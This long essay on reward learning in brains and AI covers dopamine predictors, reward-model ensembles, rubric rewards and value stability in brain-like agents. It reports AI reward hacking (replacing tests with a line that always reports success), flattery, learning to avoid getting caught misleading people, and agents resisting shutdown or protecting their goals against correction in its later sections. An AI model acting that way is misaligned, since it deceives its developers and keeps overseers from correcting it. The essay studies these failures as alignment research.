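Correction comes after an action, so it can come too late to prevent harm. An animal that dies from eating a poisonous mushroom can't learn from the mistake, which is one reason to have innate reactions, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, that work before any learning. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update after it had already validated users' delusions. Correcting an evaluator may also fail to repair the policy it trained, as the later rounds of iterated RLHF showed. A KL penalty can at least limit how much a policy changes before anyone discovers the evaluator's mistake.

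An agent also has to visit a situation to be corrected about it. Suppose a dog bites a child, who then gives all dogs a value of −1, although the average encounter would be worth +0.2. If the child avoids dogs from then on, the estimate stays at −1. Human feedback can also miss situations. Christiano and colleagues noted that their contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate the labels in a narrow part of the game. Some agents may avoid an experience on purpose to keep their values from changing, as when a nonsmoker refuses a first cigarette for fear of getting addicted.

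Correction moves an evaluator toward its ground truth, even if an agent can exploit that ground truth. Suppose a person values an addictive drug at −0.5, but taking it produces an innate reward of 1. At a learning rate of 0.5, three doses raise the value to 0.25, 0.63 and 0.81. With each dose, the person predicts the innate reward more accurately but becomes worse at judging whether the drug is good for them.

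Byrnes expects the same problem in a brain-like agent whose reward includes human approval. The better its evaluator predicts that reward, the more highly it may rate a plan to force people to approve. More frequent feedback wouldn't help if the agent could control it. He therefore considers whether developers should sometimes switch off updates to an agent's desires, much as the brain may stop its spider predictor from learning when no spider is in view.

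## Many specialized predictors and the single reward number

When correction would come too late, an agent may still be protected by having more than one evaluator. A diner who looks forward to a third dessert may also feel slightly sick at the thought of it, and that can stop the order before the first bite. Engineers sometimes score a chatbot's answers with several reward models for a similar reason. But having several predictors can mean different things:

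- An *array* predicts different quantities. One predictor might forecast nausea, another a salty taste and another goosebumps.
- An *ensemble* predicts the same quantity several times. Five reward models might each estimate how much people would like an answer.
- A *single critic* predicts one total, such as all the reward still to come.

The members of an ensemble all predict the same quantity, so when they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. This disagreement can reveal that a predictor is faulty. The predictors in an array predict different quantities, and their outputs can differ without any of them being wrong. For example, a dessert can be both delicious and sickening. The main benefit of an array is that it keeps information that a single total would lose.

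### The sofa and the gym

Byrnes proposes that the brain has dozens to hundreds of visceral predictors alongside a single valence guess. Part of his case comes from introspection. People can't salivate or widen their pupils on command the way they can wiggle a thumb, which makes sense if each of those reactions has its own teaching signal that the rest of the brain doesn't control.

He also points to fruit flies, which have an array of small learning circuits that use dopamine as a teaching signal. Fruit fly larvae have only about 120 dopamine neurons. *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila* reports that four of the neurons that reach the larva's smell-learning center each encode a different aspect of punishment, and that one is especially important for salt. This shows that evolution can build such an array, though a mammal's brain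 may work differently.

A single valence signal, alongside the specialized predictors, would let the brain compare different kinds of value. A person deciding between the sofa and the gym can't do both, so the brain must weigh comfort, health and vanity against each other. A commenter suggested to Byrnes that the brain might instead contain independent value systems, such as an old one for sugar and a newer one for social status. Byrnes replied that a single signal was the only solution to this problem he had heard of that made sense to him. He speculates that even a bacterium might combine food, toxins and temperature into one measure of how well it is doing.

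An agent with a single reward signal can still divide its time between drives. Byrnes's example is a reward of log(eating) + log(social status). Going from 1 unit of food to 2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while going from 9 to 10 adds only 0.11, so a well-fed agent will turn to seeking social status.

Some dopamine neurons do seem to signal overall value. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) had monkeys bid for juice under rules that made accurate bids the best strategy. The monkeys' bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and their dopamine responses varied with the bids, so the neurons were tracking how much the juice was worth to the monkey at that moment. This is consistent with a common currency for reward, but comparing different kinds of reward would be a stronger test.

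Byrnes's argument shows only that the considerations must be combined before the animal acts. They could stay separate until then, which would help when the animal's needs change.

### Separate values for food and water

In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) propose that the brain learns a separate value function for each type of reward and combines them only when it needs to choose. The total reward in situation x is

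r(x) = m₁r₁(x) + m₂r₂(x) + …

where r₁ might be food, r₂ water, and m₁ and m₂ the current strength of hunger and thirst. Each type of reward has its own TD error, δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x), which trains its own value function. The animal then adds up the values, weighted by its current drives:

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

Suppose an animal has learned that an orchard is worth 0.9 for food and 0.1 for water, and a stream 0.2 for food and 0.8 for water.

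| State of the animal | Hunger weight | Thirst weight | Value of the orchard | Value of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 1 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Thirsty | 0.2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

As soon as the animal becomes thirsty, it prefers the stream. An animal that had learned only the totals while hungry would still rate the orchard at 0.92 and the stream at 0.36. At a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate for the orchard would fall to 0.60, 0.44 and 0.36 over the next three visits, so it would rate the two places equally only after the third.

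The same reweighting can explain why the rats in the Dead Sea experiment suddenly approached the salt lever. Planning with a world model could explain it too, but Millidge and colleagues point out that flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behavior to their needs. If the drives stay constant, the reweighting model gives exactly the same values as ordinary TD learning, so researchers can distinguish them only by changing an animal's needs or by looking at individual neurons.

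Millidge and colleagues reanalyzed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, which saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. Across the neurons, the correlation between responses to the largest juice reward and responses to the largest banana reward was close to zero and slightly negative. It should have been positive if every neuron signaled the same overall error. One neuron fired less than usual at the picture for the largest piece of banana, the monkey's second-favorite reward. In 7 of the 19 neurons, the response to value depended significantly on the type of reward.

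Most of the neurons seemed to carry mixtures of food and fluid errors, which doesn't fit an array in which each quantity has its own dopamine neurons. But in the researchers' simulation, a network with random connections still learned separate values from mixed signals. Byrnes's array could therefore exist in some form even if nobody finds a dopamine neuron devoted to a single reaction. The data come from one animal, and Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary.

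Another problem with the basic model is that it learns about food equally well whether or not the animal is hungry. Real animals seem to learn more about a reward when they need it. Fish that first encountered a stimulus while hungry later chose it more often than an equally tasty alternative they had encountered while full. Millidge and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying each error by the current drive. Taken literally, this means an animal with no thirst at all would learn nothing about where to find water, and would have no water value to reweight later.

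A weighted sum also misses how needs interact. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, suggest that animals try to reduce the distance between their current state and a desired state, or *setpoint*. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of both food and water. Its distance from the setpoint is √(3² + 3²) = 4.24. One unit of food and one of water would reduce the distance to 2.83, while two units of food would reduce it only to 3.16. A sum with equal weights would rate both options the same. Juechems and Summerfield think people may also have setpoints for things like money, professional status and moral worth.

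### What a variety of dopamine signals means

Dopamine neurons respond to many different things, but that alone does not show that the brain has many separate predictors. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes an experiment in which Ben Engelhard and Ilana Witten recorded dopamine neurons in mice running through a virtual maze. Towers appeared on the left and right, and a mouse earned a reward for turning toward the side that had shown more of them. Some neurons responded to the towers and others to the mouse's position or the direction it was facing, a variety that surprised their colleague, the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw. But nearly all of the neurons responded to the reward in much the same way.

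Daw, Witten and their colleagues explained this in 2024 with a single total whose parts are spread across many neurons. The value of a situation is a weighted sum of features, such as position in the maze and the towers seen so far. Each neuron receives an equal share of the reward but information about only one feature:

δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γφᵢ′ − φᵢ)

Here N is the number of neurons, φᵢ is the current strength of a feature, φᵢ′ is its strength a moment later, and wᵢ is its weight. These errors sum to the ordinary TD error.

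Suppose there is no discounting and there are two neurons, one for position with a weight of 0.3 and one for towers with a weight of 0.5. When a tower appears and its feature goes from 0 to 1, the tower neuron's error is 0.5 and the position neuron's is 0. At the end of the maze, both features are 1, so the mouse expects a reward of 0.8. If a reward of 1 arrives and both features drop to 0, the position neuron's error is 0.2 and the tower neuron's is 0, which add up to 1 − 0.8. Without the reward, the errors would be −0.3 and −0.5. So the neurons respond differently to towers, but the reward raises the activity of both by 0.5.

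In the recordings, tower-sensitive neurons responded much more when a tower appeared on the side that already had more towers, making a correct choice more likely, than when one appeared on the side with fewer. A neuron that only detected towers would respond equally in both cases, so this supports the idea that these neurons signal part of a prediction error. However, the neuroscientist Joshua Dudman told The Transmitter that the model matches the general pattern of the data but not the exact numbers.

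Byrnes now considers this model the closest match in the literature to his view of the valence circuit, though not a perfect one. The model also weakens the case for his visceral predictors, because a single valence signal could produce much of the variety by itself.

An error signal about something that doesn't affect total reward would be better evidence for an array of predictors. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, found that dopamine neurons in rats fired more when the flavor of a reward unexpectedly changed, as well as when its amount increased. If the flavors were equally good, an error in total reward can't explain the response to flavor. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* shows how the brain could make several kinds of prediction with similar circuits.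 In each of three regions of the striatum, stimulating neurons produced the pattern of dopamine release that TD learning predicts, so the same calculation may be running on different inputs.

### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Neurons can also differ while predicting the same quantity. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) proposed that the brain learns the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average.

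Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. A predictor that learns equally from good and bad surprises will settle at 5. One that learns four times as fast from good surprises will settle at 8, where the upward updates, 4 × (10 − 8), balance the downward updates, 8 − 0. One that learns four times as fast from bad surprises will settle at 2. If the reward were always 5, all three would settle at 5. The gap between the highest and lowest predictions therefore shows how uncertain the reward is.

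Dabney and colleagues tested this on dopamine neurons in mice. According to the summary in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, the neurons differed in how large a reward had to be to count as a good surprise. As the theory predicts, neurons that gave more weight to good surprises tended to need a larger reward. The researchers could also work out the range of rewards from the neurons' combined activity. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain.

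Lowet, Zheng and colleagues looked for the same information in the striatum in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2025). Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 4* (2025), a summary of a talk by Lowet, describes the results as causal evidence that the brain represents a full distribution of value, using groups of neurons with opposing roles. Sousa (2024) extended the theory to cover when a reward will arrive as well as how large it will be. For example, a restaurant that always takes ten minutes has the same average wait as one that is equally likely to take no time or twenty minutes, but the second is riskier for someone with a train to catch.

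These optimistic and pessimistic predictors form an unusual ensemble because their biases differ by design. They measure risk, which is how much outcomes vary, rather than ignorance, which is a lack of relevant experience. An animal that has seen a thousand fair coin flips knows how uncertain the next one is. But a reward model that has never seen a certain kind of answer may give it a high score with no indication that the score is unreliable. Even a brain that represents risk perfectly could similarly overvalue a plan unlike anything it has learned about.

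### Is one reward enough?

In 2021, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind argued in *Reward is enough* that maximizing a reward could be enough to produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. Byrnes objected that different parts of an agent may need different rewards, with a young songbird as his main example. The part of the brain that controls singing should get more reward when the song sounds better. But the part that decides whether to practice should get more reward for practicing when the song sounds worse, because a bad singer needs more practice. If both parts received the first signal, an expert would enjoy practicing and a beginner would give up. Byrnes says evolution solved this problem by giving the two parts separate signals.

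One commenter replied that a clever enough bird could manage with a single reward. It might notice that a minute of practice improved its song, work out where the improvement would lead, and keep practicing. The commenter later withdrew most of the argument, but a single reward for a good song does give a long-lived, far-sighted learner a reason to practice. With separate rewards, a young bird doesn't have to discover that reason for itself.

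This position is compatible with Byrnes's argument for a common currency. The bird needs a common currency to choose between singing and looking for food, but it doesn't need to train every part of its brain on the result of that comparison. In Byrnes's theory, beliefs and desires likewise have separate training signals.

Byrnes suggested a similar separation for AI. Suppose an AI is trying to invent a better solar panel. If the same reward trains both its planning and its conversation, it may learn to say whatever gets the panel built, even if it misleads its developers. Byrnes would train the AI's choice of words with a separate reward for clear and honest communication. The planning part could still learn to influence the speaking part, but developers could at least make that difficult.

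In simulations published in 2023, Zack Dulberg and colleagues tested a different form of separation in agents that had to keep several bodily needs in balance. Some agents had a separate learner for each need, while others had a single learner trained on one combined measure of success. The agents with separate learners coped better with changing environments and with larger numbers of needs. They also explored more without any added incentive, because trying to meet one need took them to places where the learners for other needs could gain experience. But they still had to combine the learners' estimates to choose each action, so the results don't show that an agent can do without a common scale for comparing needs.

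### Five reward models instead of one

The best evidence that extra predictors can limit overoptimization comes from ensembles. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated the gold-model experiment with five proxy reward models instead of one. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies in the main tests had 44 million. All five proxies started from the same language model and were trained on the same data, differing only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. In some tests, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

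They combined the five scores in three ways. One was to take the mean. Another was to take the lowest score, which they call *worst-case optimization*. The last, *uncertainty-weighted optimization*, subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean − λ × variance

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The table shows how the three rules would treat some made-up scores, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
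|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad answer that fools four models | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks the bad answer that four models overrate above the ordinary one, while both cautious rules rank the ordinary one higher. No rule helps when all five models make the same mistake.

With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. The cautious rules did not overoptimize, even when choosing from 12,500 answers, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

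PPO was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably lowered the gold score. Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance between the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only by about 20% when it was penalized for their disagreement. Larger reward models and more data still helped, and adding a fifth model to a group of four made little difference.

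These gains probably depend on the kind of error in the experiment. Randomly reversed labels don't train every model to make the same mistake. But if human annotators consistently prefer long or flattering answers, all five models will learn that preference and their scores will agree. This test can't reveal that problem, and neither could the original gold-model experiment.

Shared errors quickly limit how much an ensemble gains from adding models. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, half of it common to all the models and half independent. The mean of five models has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and the mean of a thousand would still be just above 0.5. Strong optimization will also push a policy toward the shared errors, because those are the ones the ensemble doesn't penalize.

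Developers could reduce the overlap by using different annotators or different base models, since reward models built on Llama and Gemma inherit different biases. Coste and colleagues kept the reward models frozen and left open whether an ensemble would help as much when developers keep collecting new judgments.

### Rubrics and weighted sums

Developers can also build something closer to an array. A *multi-attribute* reward model gives separate scores for qualities such as correctness, clarity and tone. A *rubric* divides the judgment further into a list of criteria, which may be specific to one question. A judge, usually another language model, checks each criterion, and the reward is typically a weighted sum of the results.

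Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for listing side effects, 2 for clarity, 2 for a kind tone and 1 for suggesting a doctor. An answer that gets the dose wrong but meets every other criterion scores 8 points, while a curt answer with only the right dose scores 5. The dose score records the dangerous mistake, but adding the scores together lets points for other qualities make up for it. If training consists of raising the total, the policy will tend to improve whatever is easiest to improve, and tone is usually easier to improve than medical accuracy.

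OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, in which users' ratings outweighed the other rewards, shows how a weighted combination can fail. Using several signals didn't prevent the flattery, because a large enough gain on one could offset losses on the others.

Other ways of combining the scores keep more of the protection. The developers could give any answer with the wrong dose a total of zero. They could also add the logarithms of the scores, as in Byrnes's example of eating and status. Under a simple sum, an answer that scores 1 for correctness and 9 for friendliness gets a higher total than one that scores 4 for each, 10 compared with 8. With logarithms its total is lower, 2.2 compared with 2.8. But if the policy finds a trick that raises the friendliness score to 90, the total rises to 4.5, which is again the higher of the two. Logarithms reduce how much the policy gains by exploiting a faulty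 score, but they don't remove the gain. Limiting the friendliness score to 9 would remove it in this example.

All of these rules still give the policy a single number to raise. Separate scores are useful partly because developers can look at them before they are combined, which they can't do if they keep only the total. If friendliness climbs while correctness falls, developers can see which score is responsible and change its weight without collecting new comparisons, much as thirst changes an animal's preferences without new learning.

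Byrnes's array of predictors would give the brain some of the same protection. A plan whose valence guess is too high may still trigger a forecast of nausea or pain, and the hardwired circuits can reject it for that reason. But a goosebumps predictor's output can't show whether a nausea predictor is right, so the array offers little protection when the one predictor that matters for a plan is wrong.

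Animals' needs can be satisfied, which is another safeguard that most reward models lack. As an animal eats, its hunger falls, and a plan based on overrating food loses some of its appeal. A chatbot's reward for friendliness usually doesn't weaken as the chatbot becomes friendlier. Developers could add a setpoint by rewarding progress toward a friendliness score of, say, 5 and penalizing anything beyond it. The policy would then gain nothing by pushing the score to 90, though it could still reach 5 with an answer that the reward model wrongly scores as friendly.

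## Whether learned values stay stable in a brain-like agent

Many people have never tried heroin because they don't want to get addicted. If they did try it, their innate circuits would respond with a large reward, and their learned evaluator, which now rates the drug as bad, would start rating it as good. They keep their values partly by avoiding the experience that would change them. A flaw in a brain-like agent's reward function could put the agent in the same position, and its designers would have to decide whether its values should keep changing.

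### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers a brain-like agent whose beliefs and desires are trained separately. The agent has to keep learning about the world to get anything important done, but its designers could switch off or limit the process that updates its desires.

If the designers let the reward function keep updating the agent's desires, those desires fit it more and more closely, including the parts the designers got wrong. Byrnes calls this *over-sculpting*. The three doses that raised a drug's value from −0.5 to 0.81 are an example. If the designers stop the updates, the desires stay attached to the agent's existing concepts, which change meaning as it learns. Byrnes calls this *under-sculpting*. Suppose a teenager decides that drugs are bad and never revises that feeling. Years later, their concept of a drug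 has grown to include hospital medicine, so they refuse morphine after an operation and suffer needlessly.

Byrnes associates updates that make desires worse with *specification gaming*, and a failure to update desires with *goal misgeneralization*, two failures that AI safety researchers had already named. Specification gaming is another name for reward hacking, as when an agent replaces software tests with a line of code that always reports success. Heroin similarly gives a person a reward without the food, warmth or company that would normally produce it. In goal misgeneralization, an agent carries a wrong value into a new situation, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin.

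By this definition, refusing heroin is also goal misgeneralization, because the value function overrules the reward function. Naltrexone, which blocks an opioid's effects, lets people change the reward itself. *Reward Function Design* adds the example of disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant for people with an alcohol addiction. These medicines make sense to the people who take them, but a programmer would find it hard to predict what an agent that edits its own reward function will end up wanting.

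### Why early stopping doesn't solve the problem

Engineers often stop training a model early so that it doesn't fit the noise in its data. This works if the model learns the real pattern before the noise, but Byrnes doubts that an agent would learn the intended desires first. A teenager whose parents punish drug use could learn "drugs are harmful" or "don't let my parents find out", and may well learn the second one first, because the punishment comes only when the parents find out. Byrnes expects an agent to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed as soon as they catch it. Stopping early would then leave an agent that tries not to get caught but is still willing to mislead people.

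The KL penalty used in RLHF doesn't help much to keep learned values stable, because it limits changes in behavior, and a desire can exist for years without affecting what a person does. Byrnes, for example, wants to visit Paris but never has.

Designers could also choose a desire and protect it, as Byrnes proposes with "human flourishing" in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). His later description of the plan adds a limit on updates so that this desire could never fade and no other could become as strong. A useful habit, such as keeping a to-do list, would still gain some valence if it helped people flourish, though less than flourishing itself. Byrnes compares the agent to a person who becomes obsessed with the moon because someone they idolize loves it. But the limit wouldn't stop the agent's concept of flourishing from changing in meaning.

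### Whether an agent would protect its own values

A capable agent may itself try to stop the updates. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that almost any intelligent system will want to keep its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a rational agent that wants to make paperclips will by default want to prevent anyone from tampering with that goal. In Byrnes's human example, a man making steady progress on a years-long project to prevent nuclear war would refuse a psychedelic drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is.

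Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve its goals only if it anticipates the effects of the change and judges them by its current utility function, which specifies how good each outcome is.

Suppose a person rates a sober future at 5 and an addicted one at −5, but would rate the addicted future at 9 once addicted. The drug's immediate pleasure is worth 1.

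| How the person judges the plan | Value of refusing | Value of taking the drug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't foresee addiction | 5 | 6 | Takes it |
| Foresees addiction and uses the values they would have afterward | 5 | 10 | Takes it |
| Foresees addiction and uses their present values | 5 | −4 | Refuses |

A brain-like agent would judge plans to change itself by its present values without any special design, because its current valence guess would rate those plans like any other thought. But it can refuse only the changes it foresees. Few people plan to become dependent on alcohol, and an agent's values could drift in similarly small steps. Protecting values also helps only if the values are good. If designers discover that an agent has learned the wrong goal, the agent may have the same reason to resist the correction that a person has to refuse heroin.

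Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject part of this argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This is most convincing when an agent simply drops a goal. A person who decides to take heroin still has their old goals at that point, so the decision seems to work against those goals. How a brain-like agent's evaluator rates the plan also matters more for predicting the agent's behavior than what rationality requires.

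Language models provide some indirect evidence. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared the severity of possible future changes to a model's preferences with how highly the model rated those changes. Larger models rated severe changes lower than smaller models did. The researchers caution that this doesn't show models actively resisting change, just as a person's low opinion of heroin doesn't show what they would do if someone offered it.

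*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tested agents in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares. Agents given standard training resisted shutdown even in very basic gridworlds. The researchers then transformed the agents' goals to give them an incentive to head for their target but accept shutdown requests, and this worked in the gridworlds. But a commenter on *Reward Function Design* points out that the method requires an agent that actually pursues its reward. An under-sculpted agent might not, so this remedy for one side of Byrnes's dilemma depends on accepting the other.

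### Why people often welcome changes in their values

People don't always defend their current values. Some radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, but many adults think the changes in their own values have made them wiser. Byrnes acknowledges the cynical explanation that people are rationalizing changes they couldn't have prevented. He still regards people as proof that a smart, ambitious agent need not resist every change to its values, though he considers resistance a very strong default.

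In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (December 2025), he explains this by an innate drive he calls *Approval Reward*. People enjoy it when someone they admire thinks well of them, and they get a weaker form of the same reward from imagining that person's approval. This makes them care about which desires they have. A smoker can crave a cigarette but wish they didn't, because the people they admire wouldn't admire the craving.

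An agent without such a drive would judge its desires mainly by what they achieve. If it wants to cure cancer, it will want to keep that desire until it succeeds. A person whose friends admire open-mindedness, by contrast, will be glad to change. Approval Reward can also support bad changes. Among friends who admire drug use, it could make a person more willing to try heroin.

Another possible exception is an agent that changes its goals so that it always honors contracts, because others would then be more willing to make deals with it, as the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticizes the related argument that AI systems will resist shutdown, because an agent may have many goals and one can't predict that it will resist without knowing how it weighs them. The same applies to resisting changes in values. For example, a person might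 accept an addictive painkiller because ending severe pain matters more to them than a small risk of addiction.

One commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* doubts that a much more intelligent agent would accept changes to its goals as people do. People may accept them only because they don't plan hard enough to see that preserving their goals would help them succeed. The commenter also thinks that desires about the present moment give an agent no reason to preserve them. Someone who dislikes a smelly passage on the way to work will happily wear a mask that stops them from smelling it, but someone who wants to finish a long project has a reason to reject anything that would make them stop caring about it. On this view, a powerful agent pursuing long-term goals could gradually find ways around its kinder impulses.

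### What Byrnes changed in July 2026

Byrnes returned to these questions in July 2026. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two related dilemmas. The *visceral reaction updating dilemma* is whether an agent should keep learning from the labels that train its gut reactions. If it does, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the designers intended. If it stops, its reactions will lose their original meaning as the world and the agent's understanding change.

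The *value drift dilemma* applies to an agent's values as a whole. Designers who don't lock in a value such as "torture is bad" can't predict what the agent will want after radical changes in technology and understanding, but locking it in prevents moral growth and makes the agent brittle.

Byrnes had repeatedly rejected a plan because of one side of a dilemma, then rejected its replacement because of the other. He now leans toward letting the agent keep updating and accepting some drift in its values, and he cites human life as an important precedent. He would also have the agent work on the problem before the world changes too much, though he concedes that philosophical reflection alone could upset its concepts. He would rely on the agent to use foresight to preserve the values it considers important.

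This answer brings back some of the under-sculpting he was trying to avoid. An agent that stays away from heroin to protect its values limits its own updates, even if its learning algorithm never stops. The outcome then depends heavily on which values the agent has when it first becomes able to protect them.

The agent could also change the world so that its values no longer prevent it from doing something. Byrnes writes that an AI that cared only about people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Adding a desire to follow social norms should prevent this, but the AI might slowly shift the norms until people accepted the drips. Byrnes imagines an optimist replying that an AI with foresight would notice what it was doing and object. He concludes that the danger is real but avoidable, and that it depends on the balance between the two desires.

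He also corrected his account of kindness, which he had associated with pausing updates because of a thought experiment about distant aliens. He now says that pausing alone produces phobias and risk aversion, and that kindness depends on what the reward is for, such as the belief that someone else is happy.

Suppose an agent's friend is recovering from a heroin addiction. If the agent's reward depends on how the friend looks, it could be satisfied when the friend relapses and hides the needle marks. If the reward depends on whether the agent believes the friend is well, learning of the relapse will lower the reward even if nobody else knows. Pausing updates can't turn the first kind of reward into the second, though it may keep a good reaction from fading. Even with the second kind, the agent could try not to find out about a relapse, so wishful thinking remains a problem.

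### Reward as a cause of values

*Shard theory*, developed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, gives reward a smaller role in what an agent ends up wanting. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes human values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. The person comes to care about the friend, even though reward produced that feeling.

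Turner applies this to drugs in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward, but only under conditions that no real agent meets. If those conditions held, the high value of a drug on the other side of the world would pass back to wherever a person was, and the person would eventually travel to take it. Real people don't explore every possibility, and an AI that tried every action would soon destroy itself. By the time people understand heroin, they already care about other things and can see that addiction would interfere with them.

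Byrnes partly agrees with this, despite what he says about over-sculpting. In the comments on *Reward Function Design*, he says that most reinforcement learning algorithms will maximize reward after infinite time in a finite, fully explored environment, but that otherwise "all bets are off". The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many of the reward function's flaws an agent will discover. Heroin is fairly easy to avoid because people know its dangers before they try it. But people aren't warned about every snack that tastes better than it should, and they eat such snacks every day. Shard theory is more convincing about large, recognizable temptations than about small ones that an agent encounters before it knows what they are.

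Turner also notes that the essay is about agents that learn a policy directly, with methods such as PPO. A brain-like agent would plan with a world model and a critic, so the conclusion may not apply to it. Turner leaves open what happens when training starts with a language model, which has already learned about reward from text. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen thoughts about reward before the model has formed other values to oppose them.

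In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx offers another possibility, in which an agent treats reward as evidence of what is valuable. It could then revise its values through reasoning, as when someone wants a donut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. It could also suspect that heroin's reward is misleading and learn less from it. If its learning rate were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the drug's value after three doses would be −0.29 rather than 0.81. The value would still become positive at the eighth dose, so distrust only delays the change unless the agent ignores the signal completely.

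### Whether values learned from people would last

Optimists expect human culture to keep an AI's values more stable than a reward function can. A summary of Pope's *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* argues that training on human writing makes AI systems more like people. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* suggests teaching an AI the way people raise a child, before it becomes superintelligent. This teaching would build on what the AI first learned from reward.

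Byrnes replies that parents shape their children less than this implies. Identical twins raised in different families in the same country have personalities about as similar as those of identical twins raised together. He also thinks that most learned values remain open to change, and that no training environment could make up for a bad enough reward function. But the twin evidence covers only people who share a culture. Byrnes himself says that a twin of Nelson Mandela who lived among the Yanomami, an Indigenous people of the Amazon, would probably have had quite different goals from Mandela's.

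The best test so far is *Value Drifts* (2025), which tracked language models' values through training. Models acquired most of their values when developers fine-tuned them on example answers, and those values persisted through later training on preferences. But in the usual preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values, so the training put little pressure on the models to change. When the researchers made the answers differ more in values, training could override the earlier values. Persistence under the usual training is therefore weak evidence that learned values can withstand stronger pressure, just as never having been near heroin is weak evidence that a person could resist it.

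### Predictions that could fail

Researchers could test many of these ideas on small simulated agents, where they can know the true score and read the evaluator's estimates at any time.

If the comparison holds, a learned evaluator should drift further from ground truth when ground-truth overrides are rarer. Suppose the gap between them grows by d at every step, and an override every n steps halves it. The gap just before each override will settle at 2 × n × d. If d is 0.01, this is 0.2 with an override every 10 steps and 0.8 with one every 40. If the errors were random, the typical gap would grow only with the square root of n, so it would double over that range instead of quadrupling. A researcher could test this by giving identical planning agents an override every 10, 20, 40 or 80 steps. The prediction fails if the gap doesn't grow as overrides become rarer, and square-root growth would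 suggest that noise matters more than the agent's preference for overrated plans.

A similar experiment could use people and unfamiliar foods. Volunteers would taste each food, spend a day, a week or a month regularly imagining eating it, and then predict how much they would enjoy it before tasting it again. A control group would skip the imagining, to separate drift from ordinary forgetting.

*If the reward has a flaw, an intermediate rate of updating should work best.* The researcher could test this in a gridworld by adding a "drug" square that gives a large reward but contributes nothing to the real task, and by changing the task partway through. Agents that update very little should fail to adapt to the change, and agents that update a lot should end up on the drug square. The commenter who questioned the human exception also doubts that any intermediate rate would work well, because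 an agent can have both problems at once. If agents perform poorly at every rate of updating, the commenter is right.

*The order of an agent's experiences should matter when it can choose what to explore.* To test this, a researcher could have some agents find the drug square early and others only after they have learned to value the real task and can foresee the square's effect on them. Half of each group would choose where to go, and the researcher would force the other half to visit every square repeatedly. Byrnes's and Turner's accounts both imply that the forced agents will come to value the drug, and that agents who discover it late and can choose will stay away. It would count against shard theory if those late discoverers sought out the drug, and against Byrnes's account of over-sculpting if the forced agents never learned to value it.

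*Agents with long-term goals should protect their values more than shortsighted agents do.* To test this, a researcher could add a switch that changes what the agent wants to gridworlds like those in *Corrigibility Transformation*, and vary how far ahead the agent plans. If shortsighted agents avoid the switch just as often, the usual explanation for self-protection is wrong. Adding a reward for having desires that a trusted observer would admire should make agents accept the changes that the observer favors.

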